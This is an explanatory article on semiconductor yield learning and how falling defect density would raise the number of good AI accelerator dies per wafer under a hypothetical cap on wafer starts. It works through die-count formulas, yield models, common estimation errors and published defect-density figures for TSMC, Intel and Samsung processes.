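# Yield learning and the number of good AI accelerator dies per wafer

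## What a cap on wafer starts limits

Yield learning is the process by which a semiconductor factory finds and removes the causes of faulty chips, so that each silicon wafer gives more working ones. Companies pursue it for profit, since a wafer costs about the same to process whether half of its chips work or nearly all of them do. It also matters for AI governance, because some researchers who worry about the pace of AI development have proposed legal limits on how many accelerators the world makes. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are chips specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, and AI developers use them to train and run their largest models. If a government set such a limit by capping the number of wafers that factories may start, the factories could comply and still make more accelerators every year, because yield learning raises the number of working chips per wafer.

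### From wafer to accelerator

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in all advanced factories. A wafer start is one blank wafer entering the production line. Machines then build circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, they deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project a pattern onto the resist, and etch away the exposed material. The result is a grid of identical rectangles called dies. Every complete rectangle is a candidate die, and one that passes its electrical tests is a good die. A packaging plant then mounts the good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the finished package is the accelerator. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced logic chips, calls its version of this packaging CoWoS.

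A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, consisting of machines, materials, recipes and rules for how small a designer may draw transistors and wires. TSMC markets its N5 node as "5 nm", although the number no longer measures any particular feature. A node stays in production for years, during which the manufacturer develops variants of it. The H100 and its successors, the B200 and B300, all use variants of N5, so a newer accelerator can benefit from the work engineers did to remove defects while making an older one.

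A defect is a local fault in a chip's layers, such as a dust particle under a film or a contact hole that failed to open. Many defects are harmless. Defect density, written D0, is the number of chip-ruining defects per square centimetre of wafer. Larger dies have more of these defects on average. At an assumed density of 0.10 per cm², a 100 mm² phone chip has an average of 0.1, while the 814 mm² H100 die has 0.81. If the density falls to 0.05, the H100's average falls to 0.41. Some dies will have several defects and others none, so calculating the share of good dies requires a yield formula as well as the average.

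Designers accept this penalty because they want as many arithmetic units and as much fast memory as possible on one piece of silicon. Moving data between separate chips takes more time and energy than moving it within one. A die can be no larger than the area a lithography tool can print in one exposure, which is 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². The H100 comes close to this reticle limit. Nvidia went further by putting two large dies in each B200 package.

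An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to go through more than a thousand steps, including waits for machines between many of them. The research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much of the world's chip supply goes into accelerators, assumes another 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator. A wafer started in January would therefore reach a customer around June. The long processing time also slows yield learning, because engineers who change an early step may not know for weeks whether the change helped.

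### The accounting identity

One line of multiplication connects the wafers that a factory starts to the accelerators that come out:

accelerators = wafer starts × line yield × candidate dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

| Term | Meaning | Can it change while the design stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | Blank wafers entering the line | Only up to the cap |
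| Line yield | Finished wafers ÷ wafers started | Yes |
| Candidate dies per wafer | Complete dies on each wafer | Hardly; die size sets it |
| Die yield | Good dies ÷ candidate dies | Yes |
| Packaging yield | Working packages ÷ packages assembled | Yes |
| Dies per accelerator | Logic dies in each package | No |

Epoch AI uses nearly the same relation in reverse to estimate how many wafers went into accelerators, dividing accelerator production by dies per wafer, die yield and packaging yield. It leaves out line yield because it counts wafers when TSMC ships them. A cap on starts applies when wafers enter production, so a wafer that the factory scraps partway through still counts toward the cap.

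Of the three terms that can improve, die yield has the most room to do so. Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85% for advanced nodes, with lower yields for larger dies, and puts packaging yield at 95 to 99% for the mature form of CoWoS. Line yield in an established factory is also high. The distinction between an old design and a new one is less clear than it appears in the table. Early packaging of Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) had poor yields until a mask change fixed the problem in late 2024, and a regulator would have to decide whether a chip made with a corrected mask counts as new. Sellers can also count more dies as good, without a redesign, by switching off faulty cores.

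Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers, each with room for about 60 dies of 814 mm². (Area alone would allow 86, but rectangular dies leave unused space at the wafer's round edge.) The factory finishes 95% of the wafers and successfully packages 97% of the good dies, with one die per accelerator. At a die yield of 50%, it makes about 276,000 accelerators. At 85%, it makes about 470,000 from the same number of wafers and with the same chip. These two yields are the ends of Epoch AI's range across products, so the example illustrates the identity, not one factory's progress.

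Yield gain is the number of good dies per wafer at a later date divided by the number at the starting date, with the design unchanged. In the example, good dies per finished wafer rise from 30 to 51, a yield gain of 1.7. Any improvement in line yield or packaging yield further multiplies the output of each permitted wafer.

Die yield cannot exceed 100%, so yield learning can at most double the number of good dies per wafer for a process that starts at 50%, and can add at most a quarter for one that starts at 80%. How much the output of good dies can grow under a cap on wafer starts therefore depends a good deal on how mature the node is when the regulator sets the cap.

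### What existing proposals count

Most people who want to control AI hardware don't propose capping chip output. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Six would track chip production, and only two would cap it.

One of the two is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI until it can be done safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training above a set amount of computation. Article VI covers chip production. Monitoring would begin when logic and memory chips are fabricated and follow every new AI chip until it is installed in a declared data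 centre. Production could continue under those conditions, but would stop at any plant where tracking proved infeasible.

Paragraph 7 of the article would also let the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the two leading states, limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limits are meant to address the risk of breakout, in which a country might stockpile chips, leave the treaty, and build a dangerous system before others could react. They are also meant to leave room for replacing old chips and for modest expansion. Scher and colleagues discuss a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring and preventing smuggling were infeasible. They prefer monitored production because a ban would give up the benefits of chips in permitted uses.

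Article VIII of the same draft restricts research on better AI chips and on "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips". If such a rule held, raising yield would be one of the few ways left to get more computing from a wafer. The wording does not make clear whether ordinary defect removal counts as a restricted advancement. Forbidding it would be awkward, because the engineers who raise yield also keep it from falling.

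*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes the other cap. Governments would divide quotas of high-performance chips among their manufacturers and license production, on the model of the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances. The cap would apply to chips, with wafer records used as evidence. Chipmakers would log each wafer batch in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would check the ledger against factory output and shipping data.

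Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, outline a moratorium on producing new AI hardware. They list inspections to verify that a factory makes no more than a maximum number of chips. They judge that such inspections still need significant work, but that the means to verify a complete shutdown already exist. They also list restrictions on material inputs such as silicon wafers. This is the closest any of these plans comes to a wafer limit, but it restricts access to supplies and does not cap the number of wafers a factory may start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also covers inspections that would compare a factory's capacity with its claims and look for unauthorised production.

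Export policy also uses counts of finished chips. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reported that in March 2026 US officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200 accelerators for each Chinese buyer, with comparable AMD chips counting towards the total.

None of these plans caps wafer starts, and no other published proposal is known to do so. The wafer-start cap is therefore a hypothetical design. The choice of unit determines whether yield learning affects output. Under a cap on chips, a factory with rising yield reaches its limit with fewer wafers, and its output stays the same.

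### Why count wafers instead

Capping wafers is practical because inspectors would have few places to visit and wafers are easy to count. According to Epoch AI, TSMC has about 90% of world capacity at 5 nm and below, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three plants support the N5 family, the source of most AI chips. Wafers come in one size, and each has an identification code that factory software tracks from machine to machine. An inspector can compare the factory's log with its deliveries of blank wafers.

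Chips are harder to cap than wafers. Scher and colleagues note that a chip's function and capabilities are difficult to determine from the outside, and they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. A count of good dies also relies on the manufacturer's own test results, so under a chip cap a dishonest manufacturer could record working dies as failures and sell them elsewhere. A wafer cap can work even if no one outside the company knows the yield, and it takes effect months before the chips exist.

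Yield aside, a large weakness of a cap on wafer starts is that most advanced wafers have nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025, or roughly 345,000 of 3.4 million wafers. A cap on all advanced wafers would mainly restrict chips for phones and computers, and chipmakers could respond by moving wafers from phones to accelerators. That shift could raise accelerator output several times over, far more than any effect of yield. A workable cap would have to cover only the wafers that carry accelerator dies, and inspectors would need to check the masks to identify them.

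Whether a cap would bind also depends on what else is scarce. Epoch AI judges that packaging and memory were probably the bottleneck in 2024 and 2025, and that advanced logic wafers were easier to get. By mid-2026 wafers were short as well. *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) says TSMC could not meet AI demand even at a reported output of up to 175,000 3 nm wafers a month. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply. Extra good dies become extra accelerators only to the extent that there is enough packaging and memory for them.

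A regulator who chose to cap wafer starts anyway would need to know in advance how quickly the limit would loosen. Foundries and chip designers rarely publish their yields, so the regulator would have to estimate by what factor yield improvements alone would raise the number of good dies per permitted wafer, and over what period, if the chip design and the number of wafers stayed fixed.

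## Turning defect density into good dies per wafer

A regulator who knows a chip's size and the defect density of the process can estimate the number of candidate dies per wafer and the die yield without seeing the factory's test results.

### Counting candidate dies

Engineers often estimate the number of candidate dies from the die's area alone. Du, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors*, use a common formula for this:

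candidate dies = π(d/2)²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term, the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, roughly corrects for the unused space at the round edge.

TechPowerUp, a database of graphics processors, lists the H100's die at 814 mm². On a full 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies. Leachman (2014) explains in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of Berkeley lecture notes, that film thickness is often well controlled across the middle of a wafer and poorly controlled near the edge. Factories therefore leave a ring at the rim, called the edge exclusion, out of the count. If the ring is 3 mm wide, d falls to 294 mm and the formula gives 83.4 − 22.9, or 60 dies. Small dies lose a smaller share at the edge. With the same exclusion,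 a wafer holds about 613 dies of 100 mm², and the subtracted term lowers the count by only 10%, compared with 27% at 814 mm².

The formula doesn't account for the die's shape. *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) compared several such formulas with exact counts and published coefficients that make them more accurate. It found that the mean of the die's width and height captures the effect of its shape. An 814 mm² die can't be square, because its sides would be 28.5 mm and the lithography tool's field is only 26 by 33 mm. Its short side must be between 24.7 and 26 mm, and its long side between 31.3 and 33 mm.

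If a die's exact dimensions are known, the dies can be counted by drawing them on the wafer. *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), an open-source tool for estimating chip costs, does this in software. The dies must lie on a grid because a saw cuts straight across the whole wafer, so the program tries different grid positions and keeps the one that fits the most dies. If the H100 die measures 26 × 31.3 mm and the edge exclusion is 3 mm, 67 dies fit on the wafer in nine rows of 3, 7, 9, 9, 11, 9, 9, 7 and 3. The corners of the outermost rows lie less than 1 mm from the excluded edge. If the die were 0.3 mm taller, those rows would hold one die each and this layout would give 63.

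The formula's 60 is therefore probably about a tenth too low for a die of this shape, although test structures and alignment marks also take up some space. Epoch AI also has to estimate dies per wafer, because neither the chip designers nor TSMC discloses the number. A count of 60 is good enough for calculating the yield gain, because the number of candidate dies is the same before and after the improvement and cancels out. But a regulator who wants the total number of accelerators needs the real layout.

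### The chance that a die has no defect

The simplest yield model assumes that defects land independently and are equally likely to fall anywhere on the wafer. At 0.10 defects per cm², a wafer with 679 cm² of usable area has about 68 defects. One H100 die covers 8.14 cm², or 1.2% of that area, so each defect has a 98.8% chance of missing it. The chance that all 68 miss it is 0.988^68, or 44%.

For a wafer of area W, the same reasoning gives a yield of (1 − A/W)^(DW), where D is the defect density. When the wafer is much larger than the die, this comes very close to a simpler expression, the Poisson yield:

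Y = e^(−AD)

The product AD is the average number of fatal defects per die, where A is in cm² if D is in defects per cm². For the H100, AD falls from 0.81 to 0.41 when the defect density halves.

Under the Poisson model, if the total defect density is the sum of the densities from each layer of the chip, the overall yield is the product of the layers' yields. An engineer can therefore calculate how much cleaning up a single layer would raise the overall yield. For example, lowering the total density from 0.10 to 0.09 would raise the H100's yield by 8.5%, whichever layer the defects came from.

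Leachman reports that the Poisson model predicts yield accurately when dies are no larger than about 0.25 cm² and average less than one defect each. At 0.10 defects per cm², the H100 averages less than one defect per die, but its die is more than 30 times the size limit. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* (Bogdanov, Bogdanova and Dshkhunyan) dates the problem's discovery to 1964, when B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs found that the model's yield predictions were much too low for large chips. Later researchers traced the error to clustering, the tendency of real defects to occur close together.

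At a given average defect density, clustering raises yield because several defects on one die ruin only that die, leaving more of the others intact. Suppose half of a wafer has no defects and the other half has 0.20 per cm², so the average is still 0.10. Every die in the clean half works. In the other half, the average is 1.63 defects per die, and 20% of the dies work. The overall yield is 60%, while the Poisson model would predict 44% from the average density.

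### Models that allow for clustering

Murphy's solution was to let the defect density vary from place to place. He kept the Poisson formula for each local density and averaged the results, giving each density a weight f(D) for how common it is:

Y = ∫ e^(−AD) f(D) dD

The average density is still D0. The later models differ from Murphy's only in the shape of f.

Murphy used a triangular distribution of defect density that runs from zero to twice the average and peaks at the average. Integrating the Poisson yield over this distribution gives Y = [(1 − e^(−AD0))/(AD0)]². The distribution represents mild clustering, since no part of the wafer has more than twice the average density.

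R. B. Seeds assumed that defect density follows an exponential distribution, in which very low densities are the most common and a few regions have many times the average. This gives Y = 1/(1 + AD0), which suits a process whose defects cluster strongly.

Okabe and colleagues, and separately Stapper, used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with an adjustable shape. It leads to the negative binomial model:

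Y = (1 + AD0/α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α sets how unevenly defects are distributed. The standard deviation of the local density is D0/√α, so a smaller α means stronger clustering. At α = 2, the standard deviation is about 70% of the average density. Setting α to 1 gives Seeds's formula, setting it to 5 comes close to Murphy's, and the result approaches the Poisson yield as α grows. Leachman treats the formula as equivalent to Poisson from α = 10, while Bogdanov and colleagues consider clustering negligible above 4 or 5. The higher threshold is safer for large dies, because at α = 5 and 0.10 defects per cm², the H100's yield is 47%, still 3 points above the Poisson figure.

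A manufacturer can calculate α from its own inspection data. It counts the defects on many dies, takes the mean μ and the variance σ², and computes α = μ²/(σ² − μ). If H100 dies had a mean of 0.81 defects and a variance of 1.15, α would be about 2. Purely random defects have a variance equal to their mean, which makes the denominator zero and α infinite.

People outside the factory rarely have such data, so they have to take α from published sources. The 2003 *Yield Enhancement* chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which chipmakers set shared technical targets, changed its assumed value from 5 back to 2 because 2 better described the defects in most factories. Du and colleagues use 1 to 3 for the 65 nm process, 4 to 8 for 45 nm and 2 to 5 for 28 nm. Bogdanov and colleagues give typical values from about 0.3 to 7. α = 2 is a reasonable middle value,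 but its margin of error is wide because none of these figures comes from the H100's 5 nm generation.

### What the choice of model does to the estimate

The table gives the yield of fully working 814 mm² dies under each model, and the number of good dies from 60 candidates. All the figures are calculated from assumed defect densities of 0.10 and 0.05 per cm².

| Model | Assumed clustering | Yield at 0.10 | Yield at 0.05 | Good dies per wafer | Yield gain |
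|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | None | 44.3% | 66.6% | 27 → 40 | 1.50 |
| Murphy | Mild | 46.8% | 67.5% | 28 → 40 | 1.44 |
| Negative binomial, α = 2 | Moderate | 50.5% | 69.0% | 30 → 41 | 1.37 |
| Seeds | Strong | 55.1% | 71.1% | 33 → 43 | 1.29 |

Stronger clustering of defects means a higher starting yield but a smaller gain as defect density falls. When several defects share a die, removing one often leaves another that still ruins it, so much of the factory's cleanup removes defects from dies that fail anyway. The models give fairly similar yields at a defect density of 0.05, and most of the difference in their gains comes from their starting yields.

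α is more uncertain than the table suggests. Over its full range, from 0.3 to 7, the yield gain in the running example runs from 1.15 to 1.45. If defects cluster at all, a regulator who used the Poisson model for its simplicity would overestimate how much yield learning loosens a cap on wafer starts.

For a die this large, the Poisson model is probably inaccurate even for small changes in yield, though Leachman considers it accurate for such changes in almost any situation. For example, lowering the defect density from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 8.5% to the number of good dies under the Poisson model, but only 6.0% with α = 2 and 4.7% under Seeds's model.

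The negative binomial model may also overstate clustering for accelerators. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that its usual form assumes clusters larger than the chip, with defects spread evenly inside each cluster. They note that chips of around a square inch (645 mm²) may well be larger than the clusters, and the H100's die is bigger than that. For such chips, they describe another version of the model that divides the wafer into blocks and treats the blocks as independent.

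If a die covers several blocks, bad and clean blocks partly average out, so its defects look more random than those on a small chip. If α is 2 for each block and an H100 die covers exactly two blocks, the die has an effective α of 4. Its yield at 0.10 defects per cm² is then 48%, and halving the defect density would multiply that yield by 1.42. Using an α measured on phone chips could therefore underestimate the gain for accelerators.

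### Why large dies gain most

The same fall in defect density affects the yield of phone chips and accelerators very differently, even when they are made on the same process. The next table uses the negative binomial model with α = 2 and the die-count formula with a 3 mm edge exclusion.

| Die area | Candidate dies | Yield at 0.10 | Yield at 0.05 | Yield gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² | 613 | 90.7% | 95.2% | 1.05 |
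| 200 mm² | 293 | 82.6% | 90.7% | 1.10 |
| 400 mm² | 137 | 69.4% | 82.6% | 1.19 |
| 814 mm² | 60 | 50.5% | 69.0% | 1.37 |

A 100 mm² die gains about 5% under all four models. More than 90% of these dies already work at 0.10 defects per cm², so even perfect manufacturing could increase the number of good dies by only a tenth. About half of the H100 dies fail at that density, so reducing defects can increase the number of good ones by a much larger percentage.

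Under the Poisson formula, reducing the defect density from D1 to D2 multiplies yield by e^(A(D1 − D2)), where A is the die area, so the gain grows exponentially with area. An 814 mm² die behaves like 8.14 dies of 100 mm² that must all work, so its gain is the 100 mm² die's gain of 1.051 raised to the power 8.14, or 1.50. When defects cluster, the gain grows more slowly with area. Under Seeds's model, it can never exceed the ratio of the two densities, which is 2 in the running example, however large the die.

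Large dies also give manufacturers the strongest financial reason to remove defects. In *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model for chips made from several smaller dies, Feng and Ma (2022) calculated that defects accounted for more than half of the total manufacturing cost of an 800 mm² chip on a 5 nm process. Designers can reduce that cost by splitting the chip into smaller dies. A cap on wafer starts would raise the value of every good die, making both defect removal and smaller dies more attractive.

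### Common errors

Companies and journalists often quote a yield without giving the die size. A yield of 80% on a 100 mm² chip implies a defect density of 0.24 per cm² if α is 2. At that density, only 26% of H100 dies would work. A regulator who applied the 80% figure to H100s would overestimate the number of good dies threefold.

Analysts can also make errors when they convert a yield back into a defect density, because the result depends on the model. If half of the H100 dies work, the density is 0.085 per cm² under the Poisson model, 0.102 under the negative binomial model with α = 2, and 0.123 under Seeds's model. Any of these is usable as long as the analyst keeps to the same model. Putting the Seeds density into the Poisson formula would predict a yield of 37% instead of 50%.

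The names of the models are also unreliable. EESemi's *Test Yield Models* (2005), an online reference for chip engineers, gives Seeds's model as e^(−√(AD)) but includes a correction from a reader, Kimo Cummings. Cummings says that Gordon Moore proposed that formula around 1970 as a fit to data, and that Seeds's own model is 1/(1 + AD). The oldest printed example of the mix-up he had seen was a tutorial from 1982. The difference matters for a large die such as the H100, whose yield at 0.10 defects per cm² would be 41% by Moore's formula and 55% by Seeds's.

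Cummings also credits Seeds with the Bose-Einstein model, Y = 1/(1 + AD)^n, where n is the number of critical layers, the ones where most fatal defects arise. D is the defect density of a single layer. If the total density of 0.10 is used by mistake with ten critical layers, the formula gives a yield of 0.3%. Feng and Ma write a related formula as (1 + AD/c)^(−c) and note that c can stand for either the cluster parameter or the number of critical levels. A value of c = 10 in a cost model therefore means that defects hardly cluster only if c is the cluster parameter.

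Like the density, the area can be defined in more than one way. Graening and colleagues multiply the die's area by the fraction of it where a defect would cause a fault, which they assume is 0.67 for a 5 nm process. At a density of 0.10 and α = 2, the H100's calculated yield is 62% with that factor and 51% with the full area. Either result can be correct, provided the density was defined for the same area that the formula uses.

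Blaming every lost die on random defects is a more serious error. Some dies fail because a film is too thin near the wafer's edge, or because a circuit design leaves too little margin for normal manufacturing variation. Engineers call these systematic losses. They may disappear at once when someone changes a recipe or a mask, or persist for years while the random defect density falls.

ITRS calculates overall yield by multiplying systematic yield by random yield. Its example is a 140 mm² processor with 90% systematic yield and 83% random yield, for an overall yield of 75%. With α = 2, the random yield implies a defect density of 0.14 per cm². Treating all the losses as random gives 0.22 per cm², which is 58% higher.

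The error grows when the analyst applies the inflated density to a larger die. For an 814 mm² die on the same process, the inflated density predicts a yield of 28%, while the separated calculation gives 37% if the systematic yield stays at 90%. The inflated density also exaggerates the benefit of reducing defects. Halving it would appear to multiply output by 1.72, while the separated calculation gives 1.49.

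Systematic losses are common enough for this to matter. In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed factories at five chipmakers, running processes that are now old. Systematic losses exceeded random ones in eight of the eleven products they analysed, and losses at the wafer's edge were the largest systematic cause at every company. In the worst cases the yield across the whole wafer was 85% of the yield in its middle. They counted occasional bursts of contamination as systematic losses, along with design and process faults.

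Leachman describes how an inspector with maps of good and bad dies could separate random from systematic yield losses. The inspector groups neighbouring dies into pairs, then into threes and fours, and treats each group as one larger die that works only if all its members do. This gives the yield at several die sizes from a single product. On a graph of the logarithm of yield against area, the slope of the line gives the random defect density, and its value at zero area gives the systematic yield.

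The method needs maps from many wafers when each holds only 60 dies. It also counts some edge losses as part of the defect density, because these losses also increase with die size. An inspector can reduce that error by comparing the middle of the wafer with its rim before fitting the line.

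## Finding a process's current defect density

A regulator needs a process's defect density to use a yield formula, but foundries seldom publish it. TSMC has released a few figures for its older nodes, mostly to show customers at the time that a new process was maturing quickly. It has released comparisons without numbers for its newer nodes. Intel's executives have quoted yields without saying what the figures measured. Most public information about Samsung's yields comes from unnamed sources in the Korean press.

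### TSMC's figures for N7 and N5

*‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* (Cutress, 2020) reports that TSMC announced in 2019 that N7, its 7 nm process, had reached 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began. Cutress also read a density of 0.10 to 0.11 for N5 from a chart of the process's progress that TSMC showed customers in August 2020.

N5's defect density was slightly higher than N7's, but N5 had been in volume production for only about a quarter, and it had fewer defects than N7 had at the same age. TSMC expected N5's defect density to fall below 0.10 in the following quarter.

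Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* gives a later reading for the N5 family of about 0.05 to 0.06 defects per cm² six quarters after mass production began, which would be around the end of 2021. This reading also comes from a TSMC chart. The article labels the curve "N5/N6", apparently a slip for N5/N4, since N6 is a variant of N7. The running example's fall from 0.10 to 0.05 follows the two N5 readings. Reading a chart by eye can easily introduce an error of 0.01 per cm², which at this level is the difference between 41 and 39 good H100 dies per wafer if α is 2.

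Tom's Hardware assumes that the N5 family's defect density is still 0.05 after four and a half years of production, though it says the true value might be lower. At that density, it calculates that a wafer holds 47 defect-free copies of the 762 mm² chip in the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top consumer graphics card. It counts 72 candidate dies, but four of them are incomplete dies at the wafer's edge, so the yield is 47 out of 68, or 69%. Dividing by 72 would give a yield of 65%, which implies a density of 0.058.

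Node age is harder to define for a family of processes. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC lists N5P as entering its fifth year of volume production, N4 its fourth and N4P its third. The RTX 5090's chip uses 4NP, a version of N4P customised for Nvidia. TSMC draws one defect curve for N5 and N4, which suggests that a variant keeps most of the defect reduction achieved on the process it is based on. No public figure shows how closely Nvidia's custom versions follow that curve.

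### Working back from a test chip

Outsiders can also calculate a defect density from a yield if they know the die's area. Solving the Poisson formula for density gives

D0 = −ln(Y)/A

and solving the negative binomial formula gives

D0 = α(Y^(−1/α) − 1)/A

N5 provides a worked example from before its volume production. In December 2019 the process was in risk production, the trial manufacturing that comes before a full launch. At IEDM, an annual conference on semiconductor devices, TSMC reported that an N5 test chip had an average yield of about 80%, with more than 90% on the best wafers. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, worked out the chip's size and the defect density in three steps:

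1. The chip held 256 million bits of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors. At 21,000 nm² per bit, the memory covered 5.376 mm².
2. Memory made up 30% of the chip, so the whole chip measured about 17.92 mm².
3. For a die of that size and a yield of 80%, an online calculator gave a density of 1.271 per cm².

The calculator's result matches Murphy's formula. The Poisson formula gives 1.25 and the negative binomial with α = 2 gives 1.32, so the choice of model makes little difference for an 18 mm² test chip. The models differ far more for an 814 mm² accelerator die, which is 45 times larger and would have yielded 0.004% under the Poisson model, 0.9% under Murphy's and 2.5% under the negative binomial. The test chip's result therefore can't support a yield forecast for a die that large.

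There is also some doubt about which chip the 80% yield describes, because TSMC's paper covered a second test chip that contained only SRAM, and Cutress found the wording ambiguous. If the 80% applied only to 5.376 mm² of memory, the defect density would be 4.26 per cm². The best wafers suggest a lower density than the 80% figure does, since a 90% yield on the larger chip implies about 0.6 per cm².

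Test chips also differ from products. This one had no self-repair circuits, so a defect that ruined it might not ruin a product, since many products have spare memory cells that can replace faulty ones. But a test chip may count as working if it merely turns on, even if it can't run at the speed advertised for a product. At 1.271 defects per cm², a 100 mm² phone chip would have yielded 32%, which David Schor of the chip-analysis site WikiChip told Cutress was a little low even for risk production.

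The defect density that Cutress read from TSMC's chart eight months later was about a twelfth as high. Some of that drop must have been real, but it probably overstates how fast N5 improved, because the first figure is for one small chip without repair circuits and the second is for the process as a whole.

### N3 and N2: comparisons without numbers

N3 entered volume production in 2022 and N2 in the fourth quarter of 2025. TSMC's recent disclosures rank both against other nodes but give no defect densities.

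In April 2025 TSMC showed a chart of defect density for N7, N5, N3 and N2, running from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after it. N2 was then two quarters from production. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reports that N2 had fewer defects than the three older nodes at the same stage, but it also describes N2's curve as starting above N5's and closely matching N3's. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* has N2 level with N5 and ahead of N3 and N7. None of these accounts puts N2 behind N3 or N7, but they differ on how it compares with N5.

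The chart in the Tom's Hardware article is unreliable both for reading values and for ranking the nodes. It is credited as "Data by TSMC, re-drawn by DALL-E/Chat-GPT", and DALL-E is an image generator that doesn't plot points to scale. The heights of the curves, the gaps between them and the places where they cross could all be wrong. TSMC's own slide, published by the German technology site ComputerBase, is the better source for both purposes.

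TSMC was no more specific in 2026. Nenni (2026) reported in *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* that Hou, a senior executive, presented an improved yield learning curve for N2 at TSMC's April symposium, despite the node's greater complexity. TechNode reported that the comparison was with 3 nm. Nenni also mentioned consistent improvements in yield and defect density for chips over 500 mm², the size class that includes most accelerators, again without a figure. Chang and Chao (2026) reported in *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* that in May TSMC gave a yield of more than 98% for its newest CoWoS packaging but none for N2. By July, TSMC was saying that A14, a later node, was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage, Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*.

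A comparison with an older node can set an upper limit on defect density only if the older node has a published figure at the same age. N7's defect density was 0.09 at an age of three quarters, which N2 reached in the third quarter of 2026. If N2 had stayed below N7's curve, its defect density would have been under 0.09 by then. However, TSMC compared N2 with N7 only before production began, and its 2026 comparison was with N3, which has no published figure. So 0.09 is a reasonable guess for N2, but TSMC has not confirmed it as a limit.

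Comparisons across many years are even weaker. In August 2026 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said defects on 14A, a future Intel process, were falling faster than on any Intel node since 22 nm, from around 2010. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* points out that a similar rate of decline doesn't imply a similar defect density. Inspection equipment has also improved since the 22 nm process, so Intel may not be counting the same kinds of faults now as it did then.

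### Yields without a die size

In December 2024 a Taiwanese newspaper reported that N2's trial yield had passed 60%, while rumours put Intel's competing 18A process below 10%. Pat Gelsinger, who had just left as Intel's chief executive, called the 18A rumours false. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Trial Yield Reportedly Exceeds 60%* quotes his post: "large die will have lower yield, smaller die – high yield percentage". He added that anyone who judges a process by a yield percentage without defining the die size doesn't understand yield.

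Gelsinger had an interest in defending 18A, but he was right that yield has to be judged against die size. A 60% yield would be poor for a 100 mm² chip but among the best in the world for an 814 mm² one.

His objection applies to most public information about 18A and SF2, Samsung's first 2 nm process. Both started mass production in the second half of 2025, as N2 did, and the industry treats all three as the same class of technology.

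Intel has said more about the direction of 18A's yields than about their level. In October 2025 its management considered them usable but not yet commercially comfortable, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind* gave 2027 as the year they would reach industry-standard levels. The next month Intel's John Pitzer said yields were improving by around 7% a month, according to Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*. TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, put the improvement at 7 to 8% a month.

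A rate of improvement doesn't give a defect density without a starting point. The 7% figure is also ambiguous. The executives more likely meant 7% of the existing yield, because seven percentage points a month would add 84 points in a year.

Intel finally disclosed 18A's yield level in November 2026, putting it at 70%, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). If the yield had grown at a compound rate of 7% a month over the previous year, it would have started at 31%. But 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) notes that Tan didn't say which yield he meant. It could be functional yield, which is the share of dies that pass basic electrical tests; parametric yield, which also requires dies to meet targets such as speed and power use; or the share that Intel can sell.

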